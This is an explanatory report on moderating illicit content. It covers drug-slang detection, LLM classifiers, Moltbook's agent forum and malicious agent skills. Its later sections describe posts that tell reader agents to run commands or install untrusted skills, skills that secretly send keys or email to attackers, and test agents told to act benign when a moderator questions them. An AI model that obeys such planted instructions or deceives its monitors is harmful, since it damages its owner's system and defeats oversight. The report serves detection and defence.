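A seller can check a list before a sale, but can't be sure how a court will weigh eight factors. In *United States v. 57,261 Items of Drug Paraphernalia* (1989), the company Contempo argued that the paraphernalia statute was unconstitutionally vague because the government could extend it to pipes for ordinary tobacco. The owner in *Posters 'N' Things* also argued that the law was too vague for people to know what it prohibited.

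The Supreme Court replied that the 15 named items provide clear guidance, that the factors and the tobacco exemption limit arbitrary enforcement, and that the knowledge requirement protects sellers who don't realise how customers are likely to use their goods. The first reply helps little with an item that isn't on the list. The Court acknowledged that items with several uses, such as scales and mirrors, "may raise more serious concerns", but it didn't have to resolve those concerns because this business sold so much that was clearly paraphernalia.

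The knowledge requirement is a stronger reply. In their *Joint Statement* on the processor Nuvei, FTC commissioners Ferguson and Meador (2026) defend a similar rule for payment processors. They accept that even a careful company will eventually serve a dishonest merchant if it takes on unproven ones. If that alone made the company liable, it would have to turn away new businesses. They would therefore hold a processor liable only if it knew about the wrongdoing, should have known or deliberately avoided finding out.

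"Should have known" leaves some uncertainty about how much checking is enough, but past cases provide some guidance. In a complaint against another processor, the FTC listed warning signs that included high rates of disputed payments and accounts used for products the merchant wasn't approved to sell. These signs are rather like the factors in the paraphernalia statute, in that a business can check for them but they don't settle every case.

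Predictable rules also help illicit sellers, because a seller who can see exactly which categories a platform restricts knows which declarations to avoid. Judging products by how they are used makes a false declaration less useful, but it leaves honest sellers of scales or pumps less sure whether their products are allowed. A rule that punishes only sellers who knew about an illicit use can protect honest sellers from punishment, but a marketplace can still remove their listings without proving what they knew.

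## Classifying a word by its context

When a seller gives a drug a new name, the words around it usually stay the same. People still write about taking it, how strong it was and how long it lasted, so a monitor may be able to recognise the drug from its context. Song and colleagues built JEDIS, a program that uses this context to estimate the probability that a given word in a sentence refers to an illicit drug or to a legal drug that someone is abusing.

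Some earlier programs also used context, but only to make better lists. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021), by Zhu, Gong and colleagues, hid known drug names in forum posts and used a language model to predict which other words could fill the gap. The most likely words formed a new list, which still couldn't distinguish the two meanings of "speed". JEDIS instead hides the word it is classifying.

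### Training without labelled sentences

Experts who can label drug slang are expensive, and their labels go out of date as the slang changes. Song and colleagues therefore generated the training labels automatically:

1. They took 46 unambiguous drug names, such as cocaine and ketamine, from a report by the US Drug Enforcement Administration.
2. They searched millions of sentences from drug-related forums for these names, and marked each occurrence as a drug word.
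3. They took up to five other nouns from each of those sentences, plus nouns from sentences that contained none of the names, and marked them all as harmless.
4. They hid the marked word in each example and trained a classifier, based on the small language model BERT, to tell drug words from harmless ones by the rest of the sentence.

In a sentence about cocaine being easy on the nose, for instance, "cocaine" would be a drug word and "nose" a harmless one.

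Hiding the word matters because the training data contains only 46 drug names. A classifier that could read them might memorise them and then miss every other drug.

The automatic labels contain errors, because any street name missing from the list of 46 is labeled harmless when it is sampled. The method also needs enough names to start with. When the researchers cut the list to 23, recall on one test fell from 62 to 34 percent. Expanding the full list with words that JEDIS had correctly found raised the F1 score by less than one point.

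### One word in three sentences

JEDIS has a second module that does use the word itself. It receives BERT's numerical representation of the word, which varies with the sentence the word is in. JEDIS then combines the two modules' estimates:

p = αp_c + (1−α)p_w

Here p_c is the probability based on the surroundings alone, p_w is the probability based on the word, and α is the weight given to the surroundings. JEDIS learns α during training, within a fixed range of 0.9 to 0.99. Lower values made the program rely too much on the names it had trained on, which reduced recall.

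Suppose α is 0.95 and the program flags any word that scores above 0.5. With invented estimates, "speed" might score as follows.

| Sentence | p_c | p_w | p | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| We took some speed and danced until six | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.91 | Flag |
| Their delivery speed was poor | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Pass |
| Oh, I love speed | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 | Flag |

In the first two sentences, the context is enough to classify the hidden word. In the third, almost any noun could fill the gap, so the classification depends on the word module. Song and colleagues give a similar example from their data, "Oh boy do I love ketamine", where the hidden word could just as well have been "Fridays". They write that combining the modules solves such cases, but the word module has very little influence in the formula. Even when α is 0.9, the lowest value permitted, the word module can change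 the verdict only if p_c is between about 0.44 and 0.56. If the probability of a drug based on context is 0.7, JEDIS will flag "Fridays" too.

### Tests on two drug forums

The researchers tested JEDIS on 1,000 sentences from drug-related sections of Reddit and 1,000 from the forum of Silk Road, a dark-web drug market that the FBI closed in 2013. They excluded sentences containing any of the 46 names, so the test covered only drug words that JEDIS had no labelled examples of. Two annotators from a cybersecurity company marked the drug words and agreed closely. About 9 percent of the nouns were drug words, a far higher share than on a general social network.

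The table compares JEDIS with three automatically generated word lists and two other methods that use context. One, the gap-filling model, hides the word and flags it if a known drug name is among the most likely replacements. The other, GPT-4o-mini, is a small general-purpose model from 2024 that was given a definition, guidelines and an instruction to be precise.

| Method | F1, Reddit | Distinct drug words found, of 178 | F1, Silk Road | Distinct drug words found, of 169 |
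|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| List from Word2Vec | 0.37 | 32 | 0.46 | 39 |
| List from CantReader | 0.30 | 17 | 0.35 | 22 |
| List from Zhu and colleagues' method | 0.36 | 17 | 0.45 | 27 |
| Gap-filling model | 0.56 | 98 | 0.60 | 102 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 129 | 0.52 | 137 |
| JEDIS | 0.64 | 101 | 0.63 | 113 |

JEDIS found 4.23 times as many distinct drug words as the lists did on average, and about three times as many as the best list. The gap-filling model did nearly as well, so most of the improvement over lists seems to come from judging each word in its sentence, whatever the exact method. GPT-4o-mini found more drug words than JEDIS, but over half of the words it flagged were harmless.

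Performance also depended on the source of the training sentences. JEDIS had an F1 of 0.59 on the Reddit test when trained on Silk Road posts, and 0.56 on the Silk Road test when trained on Reddit posts. A marketplace whose users rarely discuss drugs would differ from both forums far more than the forums differ from each other.

### False alarms when the word is hidden

A third of the words that JEDIS flagged on Reddit were harmless, as were 42 percent of those it flagged on Silk Road. The reported precision and recall imply that the word module reduced false alarms from about 150 to about 139 among some 4,100 harmless nouns in the Reddit test. On Silk Road, it reduced them from about 270 to 237. Most of the false alarms therefore remained even after JEDIS took the word into account.

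Many false positives came from legal substances such as alcohol and caffeine, which people discuss much as they discuss illegal drugs. A list of permitted words can remove these, but it doesn't help with prescription medicines that some people take to get high. Song and colleagues cite a post asking whether the stimulant Vyvanse would spoil the writer's progress at the gym. The sentence is clearly about a drug, but it doesn't show whether the writer has a prescription.

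Giving JEDIS up to three sentences of context on either side raised precision but sharply reduced recall. The researchers attribute this to errors in the automatic labels. Training only on sentences whose context clearly indicated a drug had a similar effect. On the Reddit test, precision rose to 79 percent and recall fell to 28 percent.

### Newer models on ambiguous words

Large general-purpose models have since become much more precise at this kind of task. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, collected 5,895 tweets containing "smack", which can mean heroin or a blow. A person who read them all judged 28 to be about opioids. A filter that flagged every tweet containing the word would have raised more than 200 false alarms for each correct flag. GPT-5 flagged 30 tweets, including 25 of the 28. The reader had marked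 the other five as unsure. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 of the 28 but flagged 72 tweets in total.

These models may have learned the slang from their training data. To test whether they could classify tweets without it, the researchers took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 others that used the same ambiguous words, and replaced those words with the names of Pokémon characters. Before the change, the four models were between 90 and 100 percent accurate. Afterwards, their average precision was still 98 percent, but their recall was only 59 percent. The tweets they labeled as being about opioids nearly always were, but they missed about two in five of the opioid tweets because the remaining context was not enough to identify them.

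The test was small, and what counts as "opioid-related" is uncertain. When a second person labelled 2,000 of the study's tweets, the two labellers agreed only moderately. In one case all four models disagreed with the human label, and the researchers looked again and concluded that the models were probably right.

Explaining to a model how people disguise words helps a little. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) added a classification of disguise techniques to the prompts of three recent models and tested the models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Their classification raised accuracy over the best existing one by 3.8 points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

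### Learning from examples in the prompt

An illicit offer may contain no slang at all, so a monitor may need to judge the whole post. Wu and colleagues did this by putting labelled examples in a general-purpose model's prompt. An operator can respond to a new kind of offer by adding examples, without retraining the model. Their data were half illicit and half harmless, drawn equally from search engines and the Twitter collection that Wang and colleagues had built. They tested small open models, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral did best.

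With 200 examples in the prompt, Mistral reached an F1 of 0.94, about the same as a version fine-tuned on 4,480 labelled posts. The researchers describe this as needing 22 times fewer labelled examples. However, the program chose the examples most similar to each new post, apparently from the same 4,480. An operator would still have to label a large pool, so the method mainly avoids fine-tuning.

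The labels on the examples were essential. When the researchers showed Mistral 32 posts without saying which were illicit, its false-positive rate rose from 8 to 42 percent, and it did worse than with no examples. The wording of the labels mattered less. Arbitrary labels such as A and B worked badly with few examples, but with 32 or more they did about as well as "benign" and "illicit". Meaningful labels still mattered for sorting posts into many categories. Placing the illicit examples last made the model more likely to flag a harmless post.

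To simulate a new illicit trade, Wu and colleagues removed all examples of one category from the prompt and tested the model on that category. They did this for 12 categories, with 64 examples in each prompt. For seven of the categories, the share of illicit posts that the model caught fell by less than 6 percentage points or not at all. For drugs, it fell from 97 to 96 percent. The model had evidently learned something about illicit offers in general, such as how sellers pitch them.

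In the other five categories, the share of posts caught fell by 13 to 29 points. The largest drop, from 92 to 63 percent, was for illicit advertising services such as manipulating search results. With no examples, the model had caught 73 percent of these posts, so examples from other trades made it worse. Perhaps these offers look too much like ordinary marketing. Each of these tests contained only illicit posts, so the results measure recall but not how many harmless posts the model would flag.

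A language model can also propose categories that nobody has listed. The researchers asked Mistral to name the activity in each post freely, then had a model group the 2,909 different names it produced. The groups included eight categories missing from the original scheme, among them usury and software piracy. When the prompt suggested the existing categories, only two new ones emerged. Free naming could help the operator of a guard model, whose written list of harms may not include the newest kinds of trade.

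### From a balanced test to raw posts

Wu and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.6 percent on a test set with equal numbers of posts from Twitter and search engines, half of them illicit. A classifier built for Twitter scored 83 percent on the same set, and one built for search engines scored 73 percent. The abstract gives 92.6 percent as the accuracy on 200,000 samples from the two sources, but those samples had no labels, and the researchers checked only 1,000 predictions from each source.

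On the raw tweets, Mistral's recall was 92 percent. Of the tweets that only Mistral flagged, 62 percent were illicit or borderline, compared with 46 percent of those that only the Twitter classifier flagged. Each method found offers that the other missed, but also raised many false alarms. Since the 62 percent combines clear violations with borderline posts, it doesn't show how many of the extra tweets a platform would remove. Wu and colleagues suggest using the model to find candidates for human review and training a cheaper classifier on the results.

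### When counting words is enough

A language model doesn't always do better than a much simpler program. In *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (2026) compared several classifiers on 4,178 pages from the dark web, keeping about 418 for the final test. One was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which received only weighted counts of the words on each page, not their order. The others included BERT and small versions of two newer language models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, all fine-tuned on the same data.

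| | Accuracy, illicit or not | Accuracy, 40 categories | Average F1 across the 40 categories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine | 90% | 72% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 74% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 | 83% | 68% | 0.54 |
| BERT | 84% | 68% | 0.34 |

On the two-class task, word counts did as well as the best language model. BERT's score of 84 percent is less impressive than it looks, because its average recall over the two classes was 57 percent, and a program that put every page in the same class would have an average recall of 50 percent.

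Llama's advantage appeared in the 40-category task, mostly in the rarer categories. Average F1 gives a category with two test pages the same weight as one with fifty, and the 418 pages averaged only about ten per category. Tran and colleagues trained the language models with a heavier penalty for errors on rare categories but don't report doing the same for the support vector machine, so some of the gap may come from the training method.

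Using dark-web pages probably helped the word counter, because sellers there have little reason to hide their products from moderators and are likely to name them plainly. Word counts would probably do worse on a mainstream marketplace, where sellers do disguise their offers, but Tran and colleagues didn't test disguised text.

### Context that the seller writes

All these classifiers use more text than a word filter does, but on a marketplace the seller writes most of that text. JEDIS works because people who rename a drug still talk about it as a drug. A listing for cream chargers can describe only desserts, so with the product's name hidden, the text would still be about whipping cream. The classifier would pass the listing, and its classification would fit the words, no matter who was buying the gas. Carpenter and colleagues oppose using their method to judge individuals, partly because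 any statement posted online may be false.

Wording can change how a model assesses a product even when the product stays the same. *E-GEO* (2025) measured how rewriting a product's listing changed its rank in a language model's results while the competing listings stayed fixed. Rewrites that kept the facts but organised them better and matched what buyers were likely to want improved the product's rank. The study tested ranking rather than moderation, and the rewrites were honest, but the model's assessment still depended on text that the seller controls.

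Irrelevant surrounding text can also change a guard model's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models acting as guards on nearly 6,800 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed 11 percent of verdicts on average, and 24 percent for Llama Guard 4. Nearly three quarters of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the guards judged a model's answers instead of the requests, 8 percent of verdicts changed. Attaching just one passage caused much of the effect.

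Sellers can disguise an offer only so far, because buyers have to understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, argue that the more a writer disguises a message, the fewer readers will understand it, and they found this pattern in tests with language models as the readers. But this limit applies only when the listing has to explain what is for sale, and the cannabis company's sham merchants never needed their listings to do that.

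## Measuring harmful posts on platforms used by agents

Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. Humans can read it, but its rules let only agents post, comment and vote. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans welcome to observe* that the agents run on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent direct access to its owner's operating system, terminal and browser. An agent that reads a malicious post and obeys it can therefore damage its owner's computer.

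Within days, security researchers found an exposed database that let anyone post as any agent, and the site went offline for about 44 hours. Meta bought the site in March and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. By then Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, though TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that two independent studies found far fewer active ones. The site was still running ten months after its launch, but all the measurements below come from its first 17 days.

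### Who wrote the posts

Moltbook had no reliable way to keep humans out. In February it added a puzzle that only agents were supposed to solve, but a person can pass it with a language model's help. Even a genuine agent follows files its owner wrote to set its personality, beliefs and posting rules.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that posted on their own from agents that a person was prompting. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps that average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour give 0.25. Li took values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

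Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5 percent looked autonomous, 36.8 percent looked human-prompted and 36.7 percent fell in between. After the outage, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 88 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li treats this as independent support for the method. However, any account that posted both before and after the outage has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record, and counting that gap would make even an agent that posts on a regular schedule look irregular. The method also can't detect when owners steer their agents through the configuration files. An agent whose owner told it to advertise a cryptocurrency every four hours would count as autonomous.

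Li also traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them. None of the accounts was clearly autonomous, though two had posted too little to classify. The Next Web reports that humans staged one of the site's best-known posts, in which an agent appeared to rally others to invent a secret language.

Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, but better evidence of what an agent will come across on such a site, since a malicious instruction is just as dangerous if a person typed it. Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* describes how a researcher posing as a bot got three immediate replies to a post on a popular board. All three were spam, and two asked the reader to run a command.

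### Three counts of harm

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) analysed the most posts, 228,684. A language model first separated the benign posts from the rest, then sorted the rest into toxic (open hostility), manipulative (covert pressure, such as false urgency) and malicious (such as scams and attempts to steal passwords). A post that fitted several categories went into the most serious one. In total, 18.28 percent of the posts were harmful. 10a Labs also grouped the malicious posts by meaning and identified 74 kinds, including attempts to get agents to install untrusted skills. Harmful posts often appeared in ordinary discussions of trading and agent tools.

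Jiang and colleagues had two people label 381 randomly chosen posts by topic and on a five-level toxicity scale. GPT-5.2 then labelled the full set. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) relied on keywords and pattern matching, with a broad scheme for posts about safety and a narrower one for attacks.

| | 10a Labs | Jiang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
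| Period in 2026 | 28 Jan–13 Feb | Launch to 31 Jan | 28 Jan–5 Feb |
| Material | 228,684 posts | 44,376 posts | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments |
| Broadest measure | 18.3% harmful | 27.0% not "safe" | 28.7% of posts safety-related |
| Toxic | 3.7% | 10.4% | not measured |
| Manipulative | 12.9% | 6.7% | not measured |
| Narrowest measure | 1.5% malicious | 1.4% malicious | about 4% attacks |

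The scheme behind the 28.7 percent figure includes posts about consciousness, ethics and defence against attacks, so the figure isn't a rate of harm. Even a warning about a scam would count. The scheme matched 74 percent of the posts on a sports board, which suggests that the keywords caught a lot of unrelated material. The 4 percent figure is closer to a measure of harm, but patterns can't reliably distinguish an attack from a report of one either. One of the paper's examples of an attack is a post that disclosed a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it.

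The other two studies' totals are almost the same once Jiang and colleagues' figure excludes posts that were merely "edgy", meaning ironic or mildly provocative. Those made up 8.4 percent of posts, and without them the total falls to 18.6 percent. This isn't independent confirmation of 10a Labs' figure, because 10a Labs' definitions of the three harmful categories largely repeat the earlier paper's wording. The category shares also differ, with Jiang and colleagues finding nearly three times 10a Labs' share of toxic posts and about half its share of manipulative ones.

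A single account may have posted much of the total. On 31 January, an account called Hackerclaw flooded the site with nearly identical messages that included the slogan "No more humans", 4,999 of them in one minute. Jiang and colleagues collected 4,535 of these messages, about a tenth of their dataset. If GPT-5.2 labelled every one as toxic or worse, removing them would lower the rate from 18.6 to 9.3 percent. 10a Labs collected posts for two more weeks, so the flood had less influence on its figure. Removing all 7,179 posts from the two spam campaigns it identified would lower its rate from 18.3 to 15.6 percent. Counting distinct messages or accounts would reduce the effect of one person posting with a script.

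The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 92 percent of the 381 posts, but a random sample of that size would contain only about five malicious posts, too few to test that category. 10a Labs reviewed about 400 posts while it was still adjusting the model's instructions and doesn't give an error rate. Its reviewers disagreed with the model most often about manipulative posts, which make up 70 percent of the posts it counted as harmful.

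The malicious category matters most to an agent's owner, and the two studies' figures for it are within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts that 10a Labs' model had flagged as malicious, which helps remove false alarms but can't find malicious posts that the model had labelled benign. The category is still rather loose, since its second-largest group consists of predictions that civilisation will collapse, all from two accounts. In Jiang and colleagues' data, discussions of tokens, trading and other economic topics made up 9 percent of all posts but about 40 percent of the malicious ones.

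Zhang and colleagues also report that the average score of attack posts was six times that of normal posts. Four posts, with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000, account for more than half of the total score of all attack posts, so the typical attack post probably scored much lower than the average.

### Questioning a suspect account

All three studies judged the posts by their text, so an account with a hidden purpose and harmless-looking posts would count as benign. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, propose questioning the account. Their program, Bot-Mod, considers five possible intents. One is genuine participation, and the other four are disguised promotion, pushing a political or ideological agenda, spam, and elicitation, which means getting other agents to reveal secrets or take some action. The procedure is:

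1. A moderator model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, reads the post and gives each intent a starting probability.
2. Bot-Mod asks the account up to three questions. They cover how it decided what to post, which links it has shared and where, and whether the moderator is right that it has an outside agenda.
3. For each intent, the moderator model plays an agent with that intent and calculates how likely it would have been to give the same answer, word for word.
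4. Bot-Mod raises the probability of intents that explain the answer better than usual and lowers the others. It stops early if it is at least 98 percent sure that the account is benign or that it is malicious.
5. It flags the account if the four malicious intents add up to at least 50 percent.

The update in step 4 is a form of Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(15.4 × s)

Here s is the average log-probability per token of the answer under that intent, minus the usual value for that intent and type of question. Al-Lawati and colleagues chose the weight of 15.4 to fit their training data. In an invented example with only two intents, suppose an account starts with a 60 percent probability of being genuine and a 40 percent probability of being promotional. Its answer gives an s of 0.05 for promotional intent and -0.02 for genuine intent. The probability of promotion rises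 to 66 percent, and Bot-Mod flags the account if questioning ends there.

The accounts in the main test were synthetic. GPT-5 wrote instructions for agents with and without hidden purposes, each suited to a real Moltbook board. Three small models followed these instructions to write the posts and comments and answer the questions. Just under half of the test items came from malicious agents. The table compares Bot-Mod with its own starting probabilities and with a version in which a language model just reads the post and the answers and gives a verdict. The recall figures in the first row were calculated from the reported F1 scores and false-positive rates.

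| | Recall, familiar boards | False positives, familiar boards | Recall, new boards | False positives, new boards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Post only | 53% | 6.6% | 57% | 12.2% |
| Bot-Mod | 67% | 9.1% | 58% | 7.0% |
| Model reads the answers | 64% | 14.0% | 70% | 15.4% |

On boards like those in the training data, questioning caught more malicious agents but also flagged more benign ones. On new boards, questioning hardly improved recall but reduced false alarms. Comments were harder to classify than posts. On the familiar boards, Bot-Mod flagged 15 percent of benign comments, compared with 4 percent of benign posts.

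These error rates would be a problem on a site where few accounts are malicious. If 5 percent of accounts had a hidden purpose, the results for new boards imply that about 70 percent of flagged accounts would be innocent. Al-Lawati and colleagues consider a false accusation worse than a missed offender. Questioning also takes about 18 calls to the moderator model per item, because Bot-Mod rarely reaches a confident verdict before the third question.

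### Whether answers are evidence of behaviour

Bot-Mod doesn't take an agent's answers at face value, because a malicious agent can lie about its purpose. It treats the answers as samples of how the agent writes, which hidden instructions may influence even when the agent is lying. Al-Lawati and colleagues tested this by telling malicious agents to act benign if a moderator questioned them. Bot-Mod's recall rose by about 3 points on familiar boards and 4 on new ones, apparently because a sudden claim of innocence doesn't sound like an ordinary participant. Recall for the model that simply read the answers fell by 11 and 13 points, respectively. This was a crude attempt at evasion by small models, and a more capable agent might give a more natural answer.

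The answers are therefore some evidence of an agent's instructions, but not of what it has done. In the test, an agent counted as malicious if its instructions were malicious, whether or not it had obtained a password or sold anything. The method performed worst on elicitation, arguably the most dangerous of the four intents. On new boards, answers from agents with that intent were slightly misleading. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover agents with honest instructions that cause harm by accident. It probably doesn't cover a flood like Hackerclaw's either, because a script may be posting with no agent behind it to question.

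Bot-Mod's question about which links an account has shared could produce evidence of behaviour, because a moderator could compare the answer with the site's records. Bot-Mod only scores the wording of the answer, and dropping the question made almost no difference to its results. Checking the answers might make the question more useful, though the site could also search its records for the links without asking.

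### Molt Road

Molt Road, a marketplace for agents that appeared at the end of January 2026, drew much more alarming claims. On 1 February, *The Autonomous Adversary* (2026), by the cybersecurity company Hudson Rock, called it a black market and described agents as able to use stolen credentials and deploy ransomware. The most detailed account is *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (2026), by Cardiet, a researcher at the security company Vectra AI. It draws on the site itself, archived pages and public posts.

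The creator had described the project as "Silk Road but for agents", after the dark-web drug market. Early pages had categories for substances, weapons and documents, and listings for leaked training data and forged credentials. In early February the site displayed active listings, recorded trades and dozens of agents. Within days the listings had disappeared and the categories had changed to services, consulting, development, content and "other". Agents could still register and trade without a human, and the site kept its reputation system and escrow, which holds a buyer's payment until delivery.

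None of this shows that anyone traded illicit goods. The site described its credits as fake and its listings as roleplay, so a recorded trade may have been only an entry in a game. One sign of real money is a Moltbook post from 8 February, which alleged that a fault let tokens leave Molt Road's treasury while the site recorded the withdrawals as failed. The person who reported the fault said they had moved the remaining funds to protect them, but Molt Road had not confirmed it when Cardiet wrote. Even if accurate, the report would show only that people deposited tokens, not what they bought with them. The next day the creator relaunched the site as an item-collecting game without tokens or wallets.

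Cardiet argues that the underlying trading system matters more than the change of categories, because it could serve a real underground market. That is reasonable as a warning about what someone could build. A monitor that relied on category names would have flagged Molt Road when its goods may have been fictional, and passed it after the renaming, when the same system could have handled real ones. A test purchase, like those investigators use against payment laundering, would have been much better evidence. Some of the advertised goods were digital, so a buyer could have checked within minutes whether a seller delivered a working credential, a fake or nothing.

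## Comparing a tool's description with what it does

The software equivalent of a test purchase is to examine the program, or run it somewhere safe, and compare what it does with its description. For example, reading the phone's location is normal for a map app but odd for a wallpaper app.

### Phone apps compared with similar apps

Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014), in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, built a program called CHABADA to find Android apps that don't behave as their descriptions suggest. Nobody had to specify what a map app should do, because CHABADA learned it from other apps with similar descriptions:

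1. The researchers repeatedly downloaded the top 150 free apps in each of Google Play's 30 categories. They kept 22,521 that had a usable English description and used at least one sensitive function, meaning one that Android allows only with the user's permission.
2. A topic model found 30 sets of words that tend to occur together, such as "map", "route" and "traffic", and estimated how much of each description belonged to each topic.
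3. A clustering algorithm sorted the apps into 32 groups with similar mixtures of topics.
4. CHABADA extracted the sensitive functions that each app's code could call, such as reading the location or sending a text message.
5. Within each group, a one-class support vector machine, which learns only from examples of normal items, learned the usual combinations of functions. It then ranked the apps by how far they departed from them.

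CHABADA flagged a guide to London restaurants whose description placed it among navigation and travel apps. The app read the phone's number, its device identifier and the user's accounts, and sent this information to an advertising service that the description didn't mention. If the description had disclosed the advertising, CHABADA would have grouped the app with others that commonly behave this way and wouldn't have flagged it.

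One of the researchers examined the five most unusual apps in each group, 160 in total. About 26 percent were malicious, 13 percent were dubious and 61 percent were benign. Some benign apps were in the wrong group, and others had an unusual but openly described feature. SoundCloud, for instance, stood out because it records audio.

The researchers also tested CHABADA on 172 known malicious apps that it hadn't trained on. They repeated the test with Google Play's own categories and with no groups.

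| Apps used for comparison | Malicious apps flagged | Other apps flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Those with similar descriptions | 56% | 16% |
| Those in the same store category | 47% | 16% |
| All apps together | 24% | 15% |

Grouping apps by description more than doubled recall with almost no increase in false positives, but only about one flag in five was correct in a test where 7 percent of the apps were malicious. Gorla (2015), in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalous Behaviors*, reports that the technique later flagged over 70 percent of new malware.

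Many of the malicious apps were altered copies of legitimate ones, and the researchers used the originals' descriptions. The test therefore shows how well CHABADA detects functions added to an app after its description was written. A publisher who writes a description to suit the malware might be harder to catch.

CHABADA also treats whatever is common as normal. Many apps in its group for money and gambling collected sensitive data through advertising software, so it flagged two poker games because they did not.

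### Malicious skills in public registries

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the registry of skills for OpenClaw agents like those on Moltbook, grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. About 78 percent of the listings had no stars or comments. Of the skills whose text the researchers could read, 85 percent showed signs of privileged capabilities, such as running commands or using credentials.

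Publishing a skill required little more than an account over a week old and a SKILL.md file, which contains the skill's description and instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills. One account published 677 of them.

Studies of how common malicious skills are differ mainly in what they count. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed cases through test runs and human review. *MalSkills* reviewed every skill its detector flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the registry's own automated verdicts, and *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) reports a classifier's predictions.

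| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries | 157 | 0.16% | Yes |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 | 0.3% | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% | Yes |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 | 0.3% | No |
| Wu, Li and Liu | 49,943 on ClawHub | 4,397 | 8.8% | No |

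The confirmed counts are minimums, because people reviewed only the skills a program had flagged. They also depend heavily on a few publishers. One actor was behind 54 percent of the skills Liu and colleagues confirmed, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub came mostly from a few large campaigns.

Liu and colleagues give the fullest account of how they confirmed a case. They first used pattern matching and a language model to select 4,287 candidate skills, then ran each one several times in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with planted fake passwords and keys and a 60-second limit. In 762 cases the skill did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside server. Two researchers then compared the documentation with the observed behaviour, and confirmed a skill only if both thought it at least probably malicious. Most of the skills they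 rejected were legitimate tools, such as those for testing a network's security. The registries removed all 157 confirmed skills.

The researchers also reviewed 413 of the discarded candidates. About 1.9 percent were attacks the sandbox had missed, which suggests there were roughly 80 among all the discarded candidates. If so, the procedure found about two thirds of the attacks. The true share could be much lower, because 93 percent of the reviewed candidates contained triggers that hadn't activated within 60 seconds.

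For 115 of the 157 malicious skills (73 percent), the reviewers found behaviour that nobody could have inferred from the public description. A skill called "math-calculator" gave an outsider control of the user's computer, and an email skill secretly copied every message to an attacker. One actor accounts for over half the set, so the 73 percent figure may largely reflect that actor's habits.

### Most mismatches are not malicious

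Wu, Li and Liu turned the comparison into one between two sets. They defined 29 capabilities, such as reading files or contacting a server. For each skill, D is the set of capabilities that its metadata declares, and A is the set that its code and instructions contain. The differences are:

undeclared = A \ D

unused = D \ A

Suppose a calculator's description lists only running code, but its script also contacts a server. The server contact is an undeclared capability. If the description also listed file access, which the script never uses, that would be an unused capability.

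Such mismatches are too common to serve as a test for malice, since at least 80 percent of the skills had one. The researchers' classifier attributed 81 percent of the mismatches it labelled to oversight, such as poor documentation, and 19 percent to hostile intent. It classified 96 percent of undeclared instructions for controlling the agent as hostile, compared with 56 percent of undeclared uses of credentials and 10 percent of undeclared file operations. The percentages for intent are rough because people checked some of the capabilities the classifier extracted, but not its judgements of intent.

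A skill's declared capabilities are also hard to determine, because publishers rarely list them in a structured field. Xiong and Zhang found 153,986 signs of privileged capabilities on ClawHub, and only 450 came from such a field. A monitor must therefore infer most declarations from prose.

A list of capabilities can also be too coarse to distinguish a skill that sends a key to the service it was made for from one that sends the key to a thief. *SkillConsist* (2026) makes a finer comparison by recording when a behaviour occurs, which file or address it affects and what it changes.

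### Reading, analysing and running a skill

Reading the description is the easiest check. It can catch a skill that is openly described as doing something forbidden, but not behaviour that the publisher left out. Liu and colleagues found that names did not help identify flawed skills, since the skills with the most flaws had harmless-sounding names.

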